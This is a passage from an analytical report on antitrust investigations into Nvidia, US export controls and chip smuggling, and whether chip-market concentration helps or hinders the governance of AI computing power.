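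Nvidia could make it harder for developers to switch to rival chips without removing anyone's models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face maintains software that helps developers run models on chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. If Nvidia assigned fewer engineers to that software, new models would work first and best on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised that the platform will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. The promise's value depends on whether anyone can enforce it and whether it covers the quality of that support.

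The department can issue a "second request" for documents, which normally delays a merger until the companies comply. As of late October, it had reportedly not publicly issued one. It has also looked at Nvidia's completed purchases of Run:ai and of SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns work on supercomputers.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired much of its staff instead of buying the company. Companies must report large acquisitions to the US authorities in advance, but they normally don't have to report job offers or non-exclusive licences like this one. Groq did not file the agreement for review, according to Catenaa's *nvidia 20bn deal with groq to be probed by senate*.

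The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal as a non-exclusive licence to avoid a merger review. Under US rules, officials must look at the substance of a deal if the companies arranged it to avoid review. But The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that merger law generally depends on a change of control, which a non-exclusive licence doesn't bring about.

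Nvidia's accounts offer some support for the department's suspicion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) values the technology at $2.5 billion and records $14.4 billion as goodwill, attributed mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology. About 85% of that value was in things a simple licence would not provide. US accounting rules also allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business. Accountants define a business differently from competition lawyers, so the accounting doesn't decide the case, but it makes the deal harder to describe as an ordinary licence.

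Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in March that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They wrote in *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026) that OpenAI had reportedly considered Groq's chips, that the talks ended after the deal, and that OpenAI then agreed to buy more from Nvidia. Other companies can still license Groq's designs, but they would not get most of the people who knew how to improve them. Nvidia used a similar structure for its deals with Enfabrica, a networking start-up, in 2025, and later with the AI developer Poolside.

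Méndez reported for Reuters in September, citing *The New York Times*, that the department could seek a fine but would probably not try to undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to report a merger is about $53,000 a day. A full year of penalties would cost Nvidia roughly $19 million, or 0.1% of the $17 billion it agreed to pay, which is too little to deter anyone from copying the deal.

### France and the European Union

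French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing. The case now centres on developers' dependence on CUDA and on Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In July 2026 Umberto Berkani, who heads investigations at France's competition authority, said "We are nearing the end of the investigation", according to The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

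He did not say whether charges would follow. If they do, investigators will send Nvidia a statement of objections, Nvidia will reply in writing and at a hearing, and a separate panel will decide the case. This process often takes a year or more.

Nvidia told investors in August that French officials are also asking whether gaming and data-centre GPUs are separate products. The European Commission decided in 2019 that they were. Defining the market more narrowly raises Nvidia's share of it and makes dominance easier to prove.

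The European Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case against Nvidia for abusing its position. It normally announces such cases. The continuing French investigation also suggests there is no such case, because opening one would take the matter away from national authorities. However, Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Commission had asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether the company bundled GPUs with networking equipment.

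Later that month the Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions. It had considered whether Nvidia could make its GPUs work badly with competing scheduling software. It concluded that widely used tools would keep the two compatible and that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai.

Run:ai's European sales were too small to require an EU review, and the Commission examined the deal only because Italy asked it to. Nvidia challenged that referral in court. Europe would find it even harder to review a deal like Groq's, because neither a licence nor a round of hiring clearly counts as a merger under EU rules, as The Next Web notes.

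### China and Mellanox

China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying its GPUs and Mellanox's networking equipment in China on fair terms, and not force customers to buy the two together.

In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. According to Nvidia, the regulator objected that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker products. Nvidia had offered those products to comply with US export controls, so it could hardly have satisfied both governments.

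China's finding that Nvidia violated antitrust laws came during trade talks in Madrid, and analysts saw it as a way for Beijing to gain leverage (Kahn, 2025, *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure*). The finding is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia abused its position. Kahn puts the possible fine at 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China. Nvidia's sales there were about $17 billion in its fiscal year to January 2025, so the fine could be about $170 million to $850 million.

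In November 2025 the White House said that China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies as part of a trade truce. But Nvidia's August 2026 filing still listed the preliminary finding as a risk and mentioned no final decision or closure. China may have quietly stopped working on the case while keeping the option to revive it.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia says it follows competition rules and wins customers on the merits of its technology. It describes Groq as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. In 2024 Jensen Huang said Nvidia's chips are so economical to run that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough". The senators quote this as a sign of dominance, but if true it would also be a strong defence, because customers would be choosing the better product.

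Nvidia also has a reasonable explanation for selling GPUs and networking together. A slow or faulty network leaves expensive GPUs idle during training, and parts that one company designed and tested as a system may work better together. This would justify offering a complete system, but not making customers wait longer for GPUs because they chose another company's network.

### Robots, surveillance and defence

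No authority is publicly known to be investigating Nvidia's conduct in robotics, surveillance or defence. The closest precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 lawsuit to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm. The commission argued that Nvidia could restrict rivals' access to Arm's technology in three areas, including computers for driver-assistance systems in cars. The UK government separately ordered a review of the deal on national security grounds. Nvidia gave up the purchase in February 2022.

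Robotics is the most likely of the three markets to produce a competition case. EU courts normally presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, and DIGITIMES puts Nvidia's share of robot computing chips at 69%. An authority would first have to establish what that figure includes. It could then examine whether Nvidia makes its free simulation software depend on its own GPUs for sound technical reasons or to keep out competitors. Nvidia's share of camera chips is tiny, so a dominance case there would fail at once.

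### What authorities could order

French law allows a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. For Nvidia, the maximum would be about $21.6 billion, based on its revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026. Fines are usually far below the limit. France fined Apple €1.1 billion in 2020, and a court later cut it by about two-thirds.

Forcing Nvidia to change its behaviour could matter more than a fine. An authority could forbid it to make GPU deliveries depend on whether customers buy its other products, which would protect rival makers of robot modules and networking equipment. Enforcing this would require access to Nvidia's order records, because a salesperson can hint at a condition without writing it down.

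Reducing dependence on CUDA is harder. Nvidia's licence terms restrict developers from translating the output of its CUDA tools to run on other companies' chips. An authority could stop Nvidia from enforcing that clause, or require it to publish more technical information. Nvidia says legal proceedings in general could lead to compulsory patent licensing. Even with these measures, customers who switched would still have to rewrite their existing code and train their engineers on another system, although AI programming tools are making both easier.

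Authorities have the most power before a merger closes. They can block the Hugging Face purchase or approve it on condition that Nvidia supports other companies' chips equally well. In the Groq case, they are trying to act after Nvidia has hired Groq's engineers and put a system based on its technology into production. Even if a court cancelled the licence, it could not order the engineers to return.

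## Whether concentration helps or hinders the governance of AI

Competition authorities treat Nvidia's dominance as a possible harm, but governments that want to control AI may find it convenient. If one company designs most of the chips and another makes nearly all of them, officials have only a few firms to regulate. Critics reply that governments will hesitate to regulate firms they need. Events since the start of 2025 partly support both views, but nearly all of these events concern data centres, and chips in robots, cameras and drones are much harder to control.

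### Why chips are easier to control than software

Compute governance means using rules on AI chips and data centres to influence who builds AI and how. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are different in four ways:

- Chips are detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power.
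- They are excludable, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.
- They are quantifiable, because officials can count them and calculate how much work they can do.
- Their supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms in control of design, lithography and manufacturing.

A government could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, to steer computing power towards useful projects, or to enforce a ban. The proposals include an international register of chips and physical limits on how many chips an owner can connect. The co-authors disagree about which of these ideas are desirable. They also warn that controls could expose private data and trade secrets, concentrate power, and encourage other countries to build their own supply chains.

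Governments have already based rules on the amount of computing used to train a model, because it can be measured. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach that total in about a month, so officials can compare a developer's figures with the chips it used. A 2023 US order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Export controls depend on a concentrated chip industry, but neither of these rules did, because an operation counts the same on any company's chip.

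### Sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of leading AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia made most of these chips, so limits on a few of its products covered most of the market.

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia said it expected to receive licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, there if the government received 25%. Kirkwood sees the H200 deal as an example of Nvidia's ability to "bend the geopolitical agenda to meet its needs".

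The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into law in January. The Bureau, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls, used to refuse licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China by default. It now considers applications case by case. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

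The government also introduced a tariff on imports of these chips, partly to profit from sales to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings it through US customs on the way to China. A 25% tariff on $10 billion in sales would bring the government $2.5 billion, many times the Bureau's annual budget. That revenue would give the government a reason to approve the exports.

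Nvidia's influence is only one possible explanation for the change. The United States was also negotiating with China over trade and rare-earth minerals, and chips were something it could offer. Nvidia has gained little so far from permission to sell the H200 in China, because Beijing restricts imports too.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

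The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. It also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there can avoid this requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

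Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of "total processing performance", the score that US export rules use for chips. About 200 B300s or 760 H200s would reach it. Two hundred B300s cost about $8.6 million, so the limit is low for an AI company but far above what a small laboratory would rent. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres.

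The remote access rule threatens Nvidia's sales to data centres across South-East Asia, so the company would have had good reason to block it if its importance gave it a veto over US policy. But the rule came six days after *The New York Times* published an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Treasury and the National Security Council took charge of writing it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The scandal probably affected the timing, though officials had been working on the rule for much longer.

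The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the licensing system, after protests from the industry and US allies. Nvidia had publicly opposed the system.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Outsiders know so little about the smuggling that the group's range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On 8 December 2025, the same day Trump announced the legal sale of H200s to China, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

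The Megaspeed case shows that concentration among chip designers does not guarantee control over where chips go. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company in November 2023, just after the United States banned sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers or experience in the business. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then obtained a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, which it spent on AI chips.

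Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. One possible supplier is Aivres, the US affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, which can buy restricted chips in the United States because export controls do not apply there. Because server makers and distributors resell many of Nvidia's chips, a regulator that has persuaded Nvidia to refuse a customer must also persuade all those companies.

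Nvidia and the Justice Department are both investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia says it has found no proof, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). McGuire calls the affair a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. The government also relies on Nvidia for information, and senators who repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed did not get a clear answer.

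### Location checks

A chip could help to show where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the greatest possible distance is

**distance ≤ 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore receives a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so cheating only makes the chip look further away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. It also cannot locate chips that never reply, so officials would need to investigate those.

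The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. That August, Nvidia objected to any law that would force it to build "kill switches" or secret access into its products, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check doesn't need to switch a chip off, but customers in China could easily suspect that it did more than track the chip, which gave Nvidia a commercial reason to worry. A week before Nvidia objected, Chinese officials had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20.

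By December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional software that data-centre owners could install to estimate a chip's location. This supports the case for concentration, because one company's update could cover most of the world's AI computing power. But smugglers will not choose to install it. A legal requirement would fix that weakness, and could apply equally to AMD and Google. AP reports that Congress was still considering further export controls in early December 2026.

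### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a reported relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. He denies sharing sensitive company information with her and says he does not believe she was a spy.

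The White House's part in Huang's return matters more for the governance of AI than the relationship does. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Trump had telephoned him twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The administration was helping Nvidia settle who should run the company while it was supposed to be investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China.

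Huang told the senators he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged the problem. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the chips. He now blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), and maintained that Nvidia had followed the law.

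Members of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee criticised Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). House members had questioned Huang for more than 11 hours two days earlier. The Senate committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he refuses to appear on 17 December.

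Nvidia's importance therefore seems to have given it access to the president and sympathetic treatment on sales to China, but not immunity. Congress has been much less protective of the company than the White House. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so the president could no longer relax them after a conversation with Huang.

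Kirkwood's warning is more persuasive on penalties. The Bureau can bar a company that breaks the rules from exporting American technology. Barring Nvidia would cut off most of the AI chips that US allies need, so the threat is hardly credible. A fine would be easier to impose, but Nvidia earns so much that it would have to be enormous to matter.

### Jetson Thor and the US threshold

Nvidia advertises its Jetson Thor developer kit to students as a "brain" for their robots and sells it through ordinary resellers. It can do this because US export rules treat the module inside very differently from a data-centre GPU.

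The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

**total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits**

Chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the advertised speed already includes the factor of two and can be multiplied directly by the number of bits. The rule requires figures without sparsity, a technique that skips zeros, and uses the number format that gives the highest score.

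According to Nvidia, the Jetson T5000 module performs 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity. This gives it a total processing performance of 4,140, below the main US export-control threshold of 4,800.

| | Jetson T5000 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations a second, without sparsity | 1,035 | 1,979 | About 15,000 |
| Bits per number | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Score | 4,140 | 15,832 | About 60,000 |
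| Score compared with the threshold of 4,800 | 14% below | 3.3 times as high | 12.5 times as high |
| Export to an ordinary Chinese company | No licence under this rule | Licence, decided case by case | Licence, normally refused |

At its advertised speed with sparsity, the module would score 8,280, well above the threshold. A successor 16% faster would cross it even without sparsity. The smaller T3000 module, which inews24 says Nvidia will release in early 2027, would score at most 3,460.

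The T5000 is exempt partly because Nvidia designs and markets it for robots. The rule's lower thresholds apply only to data-centre chips and cover some with scores as low as 1,600, depending on how much performance they fit into each square millimetre. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,140 would need a licence for China. Even above 4,800, a robot chip could qualify for simplified procedures. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended this part of the rules in April 2026 but changed only a date.

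A product guide by NVIDIA (2025) lists the company's closely related Thor kit for vehicles under category 4A994.L, which is much less restrictive than the category for data-centre GPUs. An exporter still needs a licence to send such a product to Russia, or to China if the exporter knows that the Chinese armed forces will use it. But a reseller that believes it is supplying a university or a robot maker has no such knowledge.

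The exemption is reasonable if the aim is to stop companies from training advanced models. About 2,900 T5000 modules have the same combined score as the 200 B300s that reach the limit on remote access, but the modules lack the fast links needed to train a large model together.

### When a robot module guides a weapon

The reasons for controlling data-centre chips mostly do not apply when one chip is enough to do harm. Two hundred B300s draw 280 kilowatts and need a building with industrial cooling, which inspectors can visit. A Thor module draws at most 130 watts and fits inside a robot, and inspectors cannot visit every workshop that builds drones. Chips also become harder to withhold once resellers have sold them around the world, and a second-hand buyer may never deal with Nvidia or an authorised distributor.

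Measuring computing power is also less informative. A model that recognises tanks needs far less training than a language model, and a developer can adapt an existing one on a single graphics card. It can then run on a cheap module, such as the Jetsons found in Russian drones. A security camera chip that performs one trillion 8-bit operations a second has a score of 8, but thousands of such cameras can help the police track a city's population.

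Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these devices would be impractical. The Jetson Orin NX found in a Russian missile was advertised at launch at 100 trillion operations a second, or about 50 trillion without sparsity, which gives it a score of around 400. A threshold that low would also catch the processors in many new laptops. Officials would have to process a huge number of licence applications for ordinary electronics, and an enemy could still use a slightly weaker chip.

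Location checks wouldn't help much either. A drone that works without a radio link cannot respond to a server, and it might explode before officials noticed the missing response. Nvidia could require each module to connect once before its first use, but a smuggler could activate it in another country and then ship it to the factory.

Governments can still make smuggling slower and more expensive. They could require distributors to record serial numbers and investigate large orders from unknown companies. Examiners who find a module in a weapon could then trace it to the last recorded buyer. Tracing would identify dishonest resellers, though usually after an attack, and would work best for new modules.

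Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips and recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute governance. They accept that governments need other tools for specialised military AI. These could include laws on autonomous weapons, export controls on complete drones, and sanctions on the companies that build them. Police use of cameras similarly calls for rules on police conduct, such as requiring a court order before they search for a face.

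### Whether a more competitive market would be harder to govern

More chip vendors would mean more companies that might break the rules. Suppose each vendor independently spots and refuses 90% of front companies. With one vendor, a front company has a 10% chance of getting chips. With five, its chance of finding at least one willing seller is

**1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%**

Vendors might also compete for sales by asking buyers fewer questions. Competition would probably lower prices, so more organisations could afford dangerous amounts of computing power. If the price of a B300 halved, the 200 chips that reach the remote-access limit would cost $4.3 million.

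Advocates of competition can answer that the calculation assumes each vendor decides independently. If the government keeps one list of banned customers, or decides on each licence itself, five vendors must all follow the same decisions. Megaspeed also obtained chips after Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling to it, so a single vendor is not much of a safeguard when other companies resell its products.

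Competition among chip designers would also leave the most important bottleneck in place, because Nvidia's main American rivals depend on TSMC and ASML too. US rules already use this bottleneck, so the government can supervise many designers through a few factories. A factory that makes an advanced chip must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless evidence shows otherwise, such as a statement from an approved designer or a transistor count below 30 billion. The November rule made it harder for designers in restricted countries to overcome this presumption.

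A wider choice of vendors would make penalties more credible as well. If AMD and Google could supply most of Nvidia's customers, the Bureau could suspend Nvidia's exports without halting AI projects in allied countries. Kirkwood objects to concentration mainly because it gives a private company economic, informational and political power over the governments that are supposed to supervise it. Antitrust remedies that helped customers switch would reduce that power without changing who makes the chips.

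This reply holds only for competitors that use the same factories. Huawei's chips increasingly come from a separate Chinese supply chain, and each one that replaces an Nvidia chip reduces what Washington can control. Export restrictions encourage that replacement, as Sastry and colleagues warned. Congress's response, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools the company can still sell there. McGuire also expects this bill to pass by the end of the year.
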